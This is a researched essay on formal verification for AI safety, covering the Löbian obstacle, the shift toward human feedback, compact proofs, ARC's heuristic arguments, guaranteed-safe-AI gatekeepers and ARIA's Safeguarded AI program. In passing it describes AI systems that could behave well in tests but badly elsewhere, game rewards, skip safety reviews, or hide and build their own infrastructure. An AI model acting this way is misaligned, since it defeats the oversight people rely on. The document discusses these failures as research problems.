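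Logical inductors, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, can be computed, though far too slowly for practical use. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone has proved or refuted them, and it revises these probabilities as it computes. They behave like market prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. One consequence is a form of self-trust, which holds approximately and in the long run:

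P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the inductor learns that it will later assign a probability above 90 percent to a design being safe, it assigns at least about 90 percent now. It can do this without knowing its later reasons, as Vingean reflection requires. But the guarantee covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, so an agent that replaces the algorithm or hands decisions to its successor needs more than this.

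*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) takes a similar approach to heuristic arguments, which make a statement plausible without proving it. It considers an estimator that turns such arguments into probabilities, with the goal that it never permanently dismiss a true statement. The paper identifies no self-referential sentence that makes this goal impossible. The estimator may remain uncertain whether it meets the goal, and its probability for a troublesome sentence may fluctuate forever. These weak requirements seem to avoid most paradoxes, but they also mean that the estimator might never produce a clear judgment about its successor.

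### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Engineers can avoid the Löbian obstacle with a fixed checker outside the agent, as in proof-carrying code, because A₁ then doesn't have to prove anything about A₂. The people who chose T must still believe that its theorems are true, but they have other grounds for this, such as decades of mathematics without a contradiction. The proofs about seL4, Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries rest on the same kind of belief. Weaver similarly suggests letting a self-modifying machine's successor think but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite.

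A second objection is that no realistic agent acts only on proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) agrees that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but defends proof as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. The usual alternative, expected utility maximization, did not capture the restriction that the agent cannot foresee its successor's actions.

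People already disagreed about how much a result about proofs implies for other kinds of reasoning. In 2016 a reviewer for Open Philanthropy attributed to MIRI the view that obstructions to proof "will also be obstructions for practical robust reasoners". MIRI replied that this did not quite capture its position. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant disputed that AI researchers generally saw reflection as an important problem.

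An agent that weighs evidence can give "T's theorems are true" a very high probability. If every generation uses T, they all rely on the same assumption, so the risk does not grow with the number of generations. This answer seems good enough for ordinary software that improves itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, evaluates new versions on benchmarks and does not need a theorem about its own reasoning.

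An agent that redesigns its own standards of evidence has weaker grounds for trusting its successor. Suppose it accepts changes on the basis of a statistical test and now proposes a test that needs fewer resources. It can compare the two on past proposals, but future proposals will come from a more capable agent and may differ from those. Small increases in the error rate can also compound. If each generation accepts a test with an error rate one tenth higher than that of its own test, a rate of 1 percent grows to almost 11 percent in 25 generations. Löb's theorem doesn't cause this drift, and a designer can stop it by fixing the maximum error rate in advance, but the agent is then no longer free to choose its standards, just as it was not free to change the checker.

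Fallenstein and Soares argue that the procrastination paradox also applies beyond proofs, because it requires only that an agent sufficiently trust its successor's reasoning. An AI system might skip a costly safety review because it expects its next version to either carry out the review or have a good reason not to. Every later version might skip it for the same reason, so the review would never happen. A deadline would prevent this failure, but it is less clear how to rule out all such failures. It is also unclear whether they would occur in systems that learn from experience, because the evidence so far comes from mathematical models.

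More recent work therefore looks for positive results about agents that don't rely on proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. These agents are still idealized, and developers could not apply the results directly to a trained neural network, which has no explicit utility function or decision rule.

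## Why alignment researchers gave verification less attention after 2017

Verification came first among the four research areas in the 2015 priorities. Ten years later, AI safety experts ranked it in the lower half of a long list. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had mostly turned to human feedback, tests for dangerous abilities, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. They doubted that proofs could cover large models or the physical world, but their strongest reason was that nobody could write the specification. Some of the methods they tried instead have the same problem.

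### How far priorities changed

Verification was never a large part of alignment research. Even in 2015, projects devoted to it received only about 5 percent of the Future of Life Institute's grants. Verification's strongest supporters were at MIRI. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) summed up the institute's view of advanced AI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

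*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out a different agenda of five problems, which did not include verification. The problems were how to avoid side effects, prevent a system from gaming its reward, supervise it when frequent feedback is impractical, let it explore safely, and prepare it for inputs unlike its training data. Amodei and colleagues praised the proofs about aircraft collision avoidance but noted that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

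MIRI changed its research priorities in stages. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence sooner and therefore thought it more likely to resemble current machine learning. On a scale of 1 to 5, MIRI rated its 2016 progress on Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a successor, at 4 and predicted 1 for 2017. Its researchers had also begun to use probability instead of provability, because most of their progress on Vingean reflection had come from probabilistic and related methods.

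*2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) describes a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The aim was to build systems that people could understand from the start. MIRI's older theoretical work remained a major focus, and Soares reported finding a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, without giving details. Two years later, according to MIRI (2020), Soares judged that the new directions had "largely failed".

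Funders had doubts too. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities, was leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety by 2017. He gave MIRI's theoretical program, which included Vingean reflection, about a 10 percent chance of being very helpful, partly because he knew of no case in which a complete formal theory of reasoning had helped fix a problem in an AI system. Training systems to reason from human examples and feedback looked more promising to him.

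O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. They then ranked 76 areas by the product of the two averages:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
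| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Robustness to small hostile changes | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

Robustness, the property that network verifiers most often prove, ranks even lower than verification. The experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. Only 11 people rated formal verification, and "tractability" meant that $10 million could produce significant progress within two years, which counts against slow projects. Nobody ran the same survey in 2015, so these figures don't show how far verification fell.

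Meanwhile, research on verifying networks grew, largely among specialists in formal methods. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine learning security blog cleverhans, predicted that guarantees against attackers would almost certainly rest on formal verification. Reluplex appeared the same year, and the annual competition for verifiers began in 2020. The decline in attention among alignment researchers therefore reflected a change in their own priorities. Max Tegmark, another of the 2015 authors, regretted this change. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro complain that many researchers seem resigned to treating advanced AI as a black box.

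### No formula for what people want

Proving that a system is safe requires a definition of "safe". Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, made this point in a 2019 issue titled *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, arguing against Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, who saw AI safety as similar to problems that programmers already handle. Shah compares advanced AI with traffic lights. A faulty traffic light can also be extremely costly, but engineers can probably write down what it must never do, such as show green in both directions, whereas nobody can write down everything people want from an advanced AI system.

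MIRI had made a similar point in 2013 with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking a certain encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest then pointed out that an attacker who tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message could break the scheme much more easily. Rabin's proof was valid, but its definition of an attack did not include this one. MIRI expected a definition of good behavior to be much harder to get right than a definition of security, because it also involves philosophy.

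A safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people want. It could rule out a few disasters and leave the rest to training. That works for a rule such as "never spend more than $1,000", but even a rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon" requires a judgment about what counts as help.

### Models too large for proofs

An Anthropic employee who had been halfway through a doctorate on software testing and verification considered even trivial proofs about large models infeasible. The employee offered $1,000 for a proof about EfficientNet, a standard image classifier, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The proof had to show how much the network's output probabilities could change if someone altered the last binary digit of one pixel. It had to cover the network's actual rounded arithmetic and could not involve running the network. The employee also offered to bet that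 nobody would prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

Someone soon proposed a trick in which the first layers have weights so extreme that rounding turns every pixel value up to 127 into 0 and every higher value into 1. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing only the last digit never moves a value across the boundary. The largest change this can cause in the network's output is therefore zero. The critic was willing to pay if this worked but did not think it resembled a useful safety proof.

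The trick illustrates the main reply to the objection, that developers can design or train a network to make a proof easy. But such a network may be less useful. Certified training, for example, reduces accuracy. Verifiers have since proved properties of large image networks, though only about how the networks respond to changes in individual pictures.

### Theorems and the physical world

The same critic argued that a theorem holds only inside a formal system, while the people it should protect are outside that system. For example, a proof about a program might assume that memory keeps its contents, but in an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring ones. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* later argued that no physically deployed system has a guarantee as strong as AI safety would need.

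MIRI agreed that proofs never provide certainty but valued them because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky had explained in 2005, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying logic is consistent. Informal arguments become less reliable as they get longer. If each step is independently 99.9 percent reliable, the probability that every step holds is 99 percent for ten steps but only about 0.005 percent for ten thousand. The advantage of proofs would matter most for a system that rewrites itself thousands of times, where small risks add up. It doesn't help if a proof's assumptions about the world are wrong.

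### Developers in a hurry

The companion survey to the 2015 priorities had already raised the concern that verification might cost too much for the teams closest to building superintelligence. Experience with ordinary software supported this concern, since companies sold unverified programs and customers bought them. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, admitted in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problem that formal methods research was meant to solve.

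The objection grew stronger when MIRI came to expect advanced AI sooner, because a new kind of AI designed for formal verification would have only a few years to catch up with neural networks. Soares conceded that MIRI's alternative algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon.

Developers could instead verify only part of a system. In 2013 MIRI suggested proving the top control layer correct, as Fisher and colleagues did for robots and satellites. AI-written proofs have since weakened the objection for conventional code. But verifying the top layer would help with the rest of the system only if that layer could recognize a dangerous action by the unverified model beneath it.

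### Quick results from human feedback

Learning from human feedback did not require a written specification. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining one. People compared about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots, so alignment researchers had a method that worked on the most capable models available.

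Human feedback was probably the most important practical reason for the shift away from verification, but it covers only the behavior people see. A model may do well on every example they judge and still fail disastrously on an input none of them tried.

### Christiano's case for keeping verification

In February 2018, Christiano called worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons why aligning systems built with existing methods might prove impossible. He was most concerned about what he called malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence for a harmful purpose instead of simply making a mistake. He wanted a model that never produces an output that a smarter overseer would recognize as catastrophic. He considered three approaches and expected them to work best together.

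In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. Some failures take too long to find this way. Christiano gave the example of a search that needs 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. It would reach about the 25th after a year and only about the 35th after a thousand years. The real world is far more complex than any training process and could still produce the next failure.

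Transparency means looking inside the model for signs that it would behave badly under other conditions. Christiano hoped that any part of the model capable of intelligent harm would also be active during training, because otherwise training would not have made it intelligent. Researchers could then look for that part without considering every possible input.

Verification, the third approach, had two problems, complexity and specification. Christiano thought complexity might be manageable if developers trained the model for verification and proved only an easy property that it satisfied with room to spare. The missing specification looked more like an "unfixable deal-breaker", but Christiano suggested three ways around it:

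- **A slow model of the overseer.** Developers train a model to predict what the overseer would call catastrophic and use it as the specification. It can be large and slow because they need it only during verification, not when the finished system runs.
- **A chain of overseers.** Many copies of a trusted model work together as a more capable overseer, which serves as the specification for the next model. Once developers have verified that model, they repeat the process. The chain still needs a trustworthy first model, perhaps one that answers only a narrow range of questions.
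- **A stronger imaginary attacker.** Developers let an attacker choose not only real inputs but also internal values that no real input could produce. If even this attacker cannot cause a catastrophe, no real input can.

Interval arithmetic already uses the third idea, because it allows combinations of internal values that no input can produce. This makes the check easier but loosens the bounds. Christiano's version would also need a program that recognizes catastrophes, even in situations that could never occur.

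One reader objected that proving something about the worst case might take orders of magnitude more queries to the specification than training the model, and that each query would take a lot of compute if the specification were a model of a careful overseer. Christiano replied that this need not be true if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn. Neither had evidence from a large model. Evan Hubinger developed the idea of the stronger attacker in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on Christiano's notion of acceptable behavior. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average would be good enough, so the specification has to cover only acceptable behavior.

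### DeepMind's case in 2019

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues were more optimistic in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019). Like programmers, they defined a bug as any behavior that differs from a system's specification. They proposed testing for bugs, training systems to avoid them, and finally proving that none remain.

Their tests used an adversary that learned which situations were most likely to make an agent fail. Within minutes, it found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. Some agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average still failed in some very simple ones. For training, they used interval bounds, which gave better guarantees on small images than earlier methods. Their verification method was sound but incomplete, and they wanted to extend it beyond changes to pixels, for example to prove that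 a network's predictions obey the laws of physics.

Like Christiano, they acknowledged that verification did not easily scale to modern networks and that correct behavior is often hard to state precisely. They suggested using AI to help with verification, and also learning specifications from partial human descriptions and feedback. The first suggestion has worked well for conventional software. Kohli later helped announce the AI-written proofs about Signal, for which cryptographers had already defined what security means. The second is harder to combine with proof, because a learned specification may be wrong in exactly the unusual cases that verification is supposed to cover, and the proof would then guarantee the wrong behavior.

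### Proofs that use interpretability

Interpretability also offered a new way to prove things about networks. Testing every input can establish a network's exact accuracy, but the number of inputs soon becomes enormous. If researchers understand how the network works, they may be able to replace most of those tests with a short argument. Jason Gross and colleagues called the result a compact proof.

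In 2024 they tried this on small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose a network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it. A proof can then check attention for each pair of numbers, which takes 64², or 4,096, comparisons, and separately check that the network copies each number correctly. The proof must also bound how much the rest of the network could interfere.

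Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding led to tighter bounds. Interpretability researchers can therefore also use the bounds to judge how good an explanation is, which is otherwise hard to do.

The main obstacle to verification was small errors with no apparent pattern. If a hundred parts of a network each contribute an error of plus or minus 0.01, the errors usually cancel to a total of about 0.1. Without more information about the errors, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1. In a deep network, this gap between the proven bound and the typical error grows from layer to layer.

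Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross later extended the approach to networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups. For 45 percent of these networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and did so about 30 times faster than they could have by checking every input. In both studies, simple arithmetic or algebra gave the correct answer, so the researchers had a complete specification, which they would not have for a chatbot.

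### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, develops heuristic arguments instead of seeking the guarantee. These arguments assume that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason they are not. For the hundred small errors, such an argument would give an estimate of about 0.1. The estimate could be wrong if the errors were connected in a way no one had noticed, but a better argument could then take the connection into account.

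In a personal overview of the work at ARC, a researcher explains how this differs from testing, using the example of estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. A tester would estimate 52 percent, assuming that the other numbers resemble those checked. ARC's method starts from one half, because nothing suggests an imbalance, and applies each result only to the number checked. Its estimate is 50.000002 percent, which is far closer to the true share.

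Testing can miss the danger in an AI system that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, because testers have to assume that its untested behavior resembles its tested behavior. ARC instead wants to estimate from the model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, even if no test has produced one. Developers would then train the model to reduce that estimate.

So far, ARC's best result is a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs. The method is more efficient than running the network on samples and is accurate on average over networks with random weights, but training gives weights a structure that such an estimate can miss. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms, because cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The overview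 says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of finding and using such structure, and calls continued failure to do so "a huge red flag".

The plan also requires a mathematically defined score for how good or bad an output is. The score doesn't need to be practical to compute, so defining it is easier than writing a specification for an ordinary verifier. But someone still has to define it, and the researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's work.

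## The return of provable safety since 2023

While most alignment researchers worked on other methods, AI systems began to prove theorems, which revived hope for proofs about AI. In 2023 Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI would soon do the work that had made verification too expensive. A larger group that included Tegmark and Stuart Russell developed the idea into a general framework in 2024, and a British government agency is spending £59 million on a program that grew out of it. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs about software, as Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can describe the physical world well enough to prove that an AI system will not do harm in it.

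### The argument for provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) only as code that carries a proof of its safety. Their argument has six premises:

1. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
2. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people can rely on a proof from an AI they don't trust.
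3. AI will soon write code and prove it correct, while people keep control of the specification and the proof checker.
4. Researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.
5. If powerful chips and dangerous machines accept only code and commands with a valid proof, an unsafe AI cannot use them to do harm.
6. A system without a proof of safety has a flaw, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

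Hardly anyone disputes the first two, which also underlie proof-carrying code. A checker for the proof language Metamath needs only 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of candidates, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to master this search as it had mastered chess and Go. AI systems proved 56.5 percent of Metamath's theorems without help in 2020 and 82.6 percent in 2022. Dividing a proof into parts also shortens the search. If each step of a 40-step proof offers two choices, there are about a trillion candidates. An AI that first guesses the halfway statement correctly has to search only two sets of about a million each.

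Under the third premise, Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specification and leave AI to discover an algorithm, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. AI could also help people notice missing requirements.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro expect conventional code to match the performance of a trained neural network, though they call this fourth premise controversial. They reason that a network learns well because a computer can improve its weights in many small steps, but that once training ends, it is only one of many ways to carry out the same calculation. However, nobody knows whether the knowledge in a language model has a compact description. If the extracted code were as large and tangled as the weights, it would be no easier to verify. Even with very small transformers, Jason Gross and colleagues needed a good understanding of the models to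 prove anything useful about them.

The fifth premise is partly political. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which chips would not run code without a proof, much as a drug company cannot sell a medicine before regulators approve it. They acknowledge that openly available AI models already run on whatever hardware people can get, so the standard would work only if nearly every maker of powerful hardware adopted it.

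### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. They derive this claim from the sixth premise, which they base on Gödel's completeness theorem. The incompleteness theorem stops an agent from proving that its own theorems are true, whereas the completeness theorem guarantees that a set of axioms proves every statement that is true in all of its models. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one model. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to violate the property.

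This is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but a possible violation is not always dangerous. Suppose a lock opens only for a secret 256-bit number. The claim "nobody without the key ever opens it" has no proof because it is false, since an attacker could guess the number. But a machine making a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have only about a 3 in 10⁵² chance of success. Cryptographers therefore prove that the probability of a successful attack is tiny, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list proofs of such bounds among the problems they want researchers to solve.

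For a physical system, a proof may also be missing only because the axioms leave something out. If the axioms don't state how well a car's brakes work, nobody can prove that the car stops in time. The car will fail to do so in some model of the axioms, even if the real car's brakes are excellent.

The sixth premise supports a weaker claim, that undiscovered flaws become more dangerous as AI gets better at finding them. There is good evidence for this. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Anthropic's latest models reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing.

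### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the idea a more general form. The 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sanjit Seshia, who had explained why a pedestrian detector has no specification, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

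- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the 2015 notation, the world model supplies the assumptions φ and the specification is ψ. In the 2024 framework, people build, audit and correct φ, and the model can express two kinds of uncertainty. If a sensor fails once in a thousand readings, the model includes that probability. If nobody can assign probabilities to what a pedestrian will do, the model lists the possibilities and the verifier has to allow for all of them.

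Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
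| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof or bound short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier searches for failures and has a formula for how much it has covered after a given time. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a full proof. The three scales are separate, so a high grade on one can hide a low grade on another. For example, a level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 world model, which is a trained simulator nobody can inspect, shows only that the simulator would predict no harm.

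### Proofs about outputs instead of weights

The new framework from Dalrymple and colleagues allows the verifier to check only what the AI produces, so the guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the network. It doesn't require confidence that a learning agent will learn to behave well, which Russell and colleagues had hoped for in 2015.

Suppose an AI plans which power stations will run tomorrow. A town needs between 80 and 95 megawatts, its own generator supplies 10 but may fail, and the line to the town can carry 100. If the AI's plan sends whatever power the town lacks over the line, the line stays within its limit even in the worst case, when the generator fails and the line must carry 95 megawatts. A small program can check this without knowing how the AI found the plan, and the same program still works after the developers retrain the AI.

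Researchers call such a program a gatekeeper. It works like a shield or the checker in proof-carrying code, except that its rule refers to the plan's effects in a model of the world. *Provably safe systems* already included both this idea and the plan to replace networks with verified code. Omohundro now emphasizes the gatekeeper and agrees with critics that proofs about the weights of large transformers are unlikely to be practical.

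The gatekeeper can verify only outputs whose effects it can calculate. A chatbot's advice affects the world through the person who reads it, so proving the advice harmless would require a very detailed model of that person's circumstances. Developers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network, which brings back the problem of understanding the weights.

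### Doubts about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued against these proposals in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). He doubted that anyone can model the physical world well enough, know its initial conditions, or check a guarantee once a system is in use.

On the first point, Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that every branch of engineering has formal models with rules for safe design. He added that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones.

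Others in the debate objected that the basic laws are of little use without good approximations. Someone who knew those laws but had never seen water freeze could not predict the unusual forms of ice that appear under pressure. Engineers usually find their approximations by experiment and add safety margins for effects they cannot calculate. The objection seems right, but it is weaker for machines than for biology. An engineer can limit a car's speed and test its brakes until a simple model fits, but nobody can redesign the human body to fit a model.

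Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection and answered it in three ways. First, the guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the chance of a safety violation at each step, is one in a million, the chance of avoiding any violation is 99.9 percent after a thousand steps but only 37 percent after a million. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. Someone also has to show that ε is that small, which takes a huge number of trials.

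Second, they argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI has to predict only the events its plan depends on, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful side effect, including those the AI never considered. The AI's own model may also be a network that nobody can audit.

Their third answer is the strongest. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can criticize and monitor them. This is a good reason to build world models, but it also means that "guaranteed" is too strong a word.

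They largely concede the point about initial conditions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that researchers cannot derive from physics alone, so they have to infer them from data and leave a wide margin for error.

Dickson's third doubt is that a machine may not match its description in a proof. Anyone can recheck a proof about a program, but a proof about a robot applies to a particular robot only while its parts match the model, and parts wear out. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for the British program, Ammann lists as unsolved the related problem of how someone who receives a proof can know that it concerns the system in front of them.

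### A machine that makes DNA

DNA synthesis became the main test case. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They write that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack at every stage, partly because synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

If the specification is that the DNA will harm nobody, the world model would have to cover what cells do with the sequence, how immune systems respond and how any effects spread from person to person, and it would need data about the people involved. One critic compared this to proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Programmers can prove that their own software resists attack because they have its code. To prove that it is harmless to everything else, they would need a description of every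 system it might reach, including bugs that nobody has found.

Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine that works out which DNA is safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list L of sequences, and the specification would be

the machine makes s only if s is in L

The proof then has a software part and a hardware part. The software must start the pumps only after finding s in the list, and nothing may change s between the check and the synthesis. This is about as easy to prove as the workshop planner's spending limit. For the hardware, engineers must show that the pumps add exactly what the software orders and that nobody can operate them any other way. This is harder, and Tegmark and Omohundro's goals for future research include a proof that sensors detect every physically possible attack.

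The list makes the problem manageable because getting the biology right becomes the board's job rather than part of the proof. Biologists would have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence, and no check would catch the board's errors. The list also falls short of the 2023 paper, which called for AI systems for biochemistry to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objections still apply to that requirement.

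### Translating a program

The framework is much better suited to tasks that involve only a small part of the world. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model consists of limits on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

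Take a C function that finds the middle of a range by computing (lo + hi)/2 with 32-bit whole numbers and dropping any remainder. The AI translates it as lo + (hi − lo)/2. Suppose the world model guarantees that lo ≤ hi ≤ 1,000,000, and write hi = lo + d. The C version computes

(2·lo + d)/2 = lo + d/2

because 2·lo is even and leaves no remainder of its own. The Rust version computes lo + d/2 directly. No sum exceeds 2,000,000, which is far too small to wrap around as the workshop planner's total did. The two functions therefore agree on every permitted input.

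Without the limit on the inputs, the proof fails. If lo and hi are both 3 billion, the sum in the C version wraps around and the function returns 852,516,352, while the Rust version correctly returns 3 billion. The checker would reject the Rust version because the specification requires it to behave like the C version. The developers would then have to decide which behavior they want.

Dickson's doubts mostly do not apply here, because the old program supplies most of the specification, the calling program can check inputs at runtime, and every deployed copy is identical to the verified one. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that equivalence is harder to define when the two programs have very different structures.

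### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The largest test of the framework is Safeguarded AI, a program of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up in 2023 to fund ambitious research. The £59 million program started in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was its first director.

The original plan had three areas. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine learning team would train AI systems to use them. Other teams would then apply the results to physical infrastructure and business, for example to balance an energy grid. Dalrymple hoped these demonstrations would build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. By April 2025 ARIA had chosen nine teams for the applications, two led from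 Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

AI progress then overtook the plan twice. In November 2025, ARIA canceled the machine learning area shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so models would probably soon gain the skills the program needed without its help. Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for this area went to the tools instead.

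The second change affected the program's purpose. ARIA dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can download a dangerous model and run it without one. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, took over. In the new plan of May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and made strengthening society's defenses the main goal.

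Omohundro has similarly described his aim as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He also concedes that an AI that hides and builds its own infrastructure could be a huge problem. The aim has thus partly shifted from proving that an AI's actions are safe to proving that other systems can withstand it.

This brings the program close to HACMS, the DARPA project that protected a helicopter with seL4. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, was appointed ARIA's chief executive (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*) and took up the post in February 2026 (SXSW London, *Kathleen Fisher*).

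ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and independent attackers test each cycle's output. The call for proposals closed in July 2026, so the projects have had at most a few months to produce results.

Results from the original plan are mostly theoretical or preparatory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 projects on the mathematics of modeling and verification, 7 of them already closed. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA highlights one application team, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, and is now building and testing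 systems with companies. This groundwork is useful but does not yet test whether a guarantee holds in a real supply chain.

### What the proofs of 2026 support

The premises about finding and checking proofs have held up well. Ammann reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. A year later, AI systems were proving properties of widely used libraries and of Signal's encryption, and small checkers confirmed the results. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted this when AI could do little more than prove theorems from an existing library.

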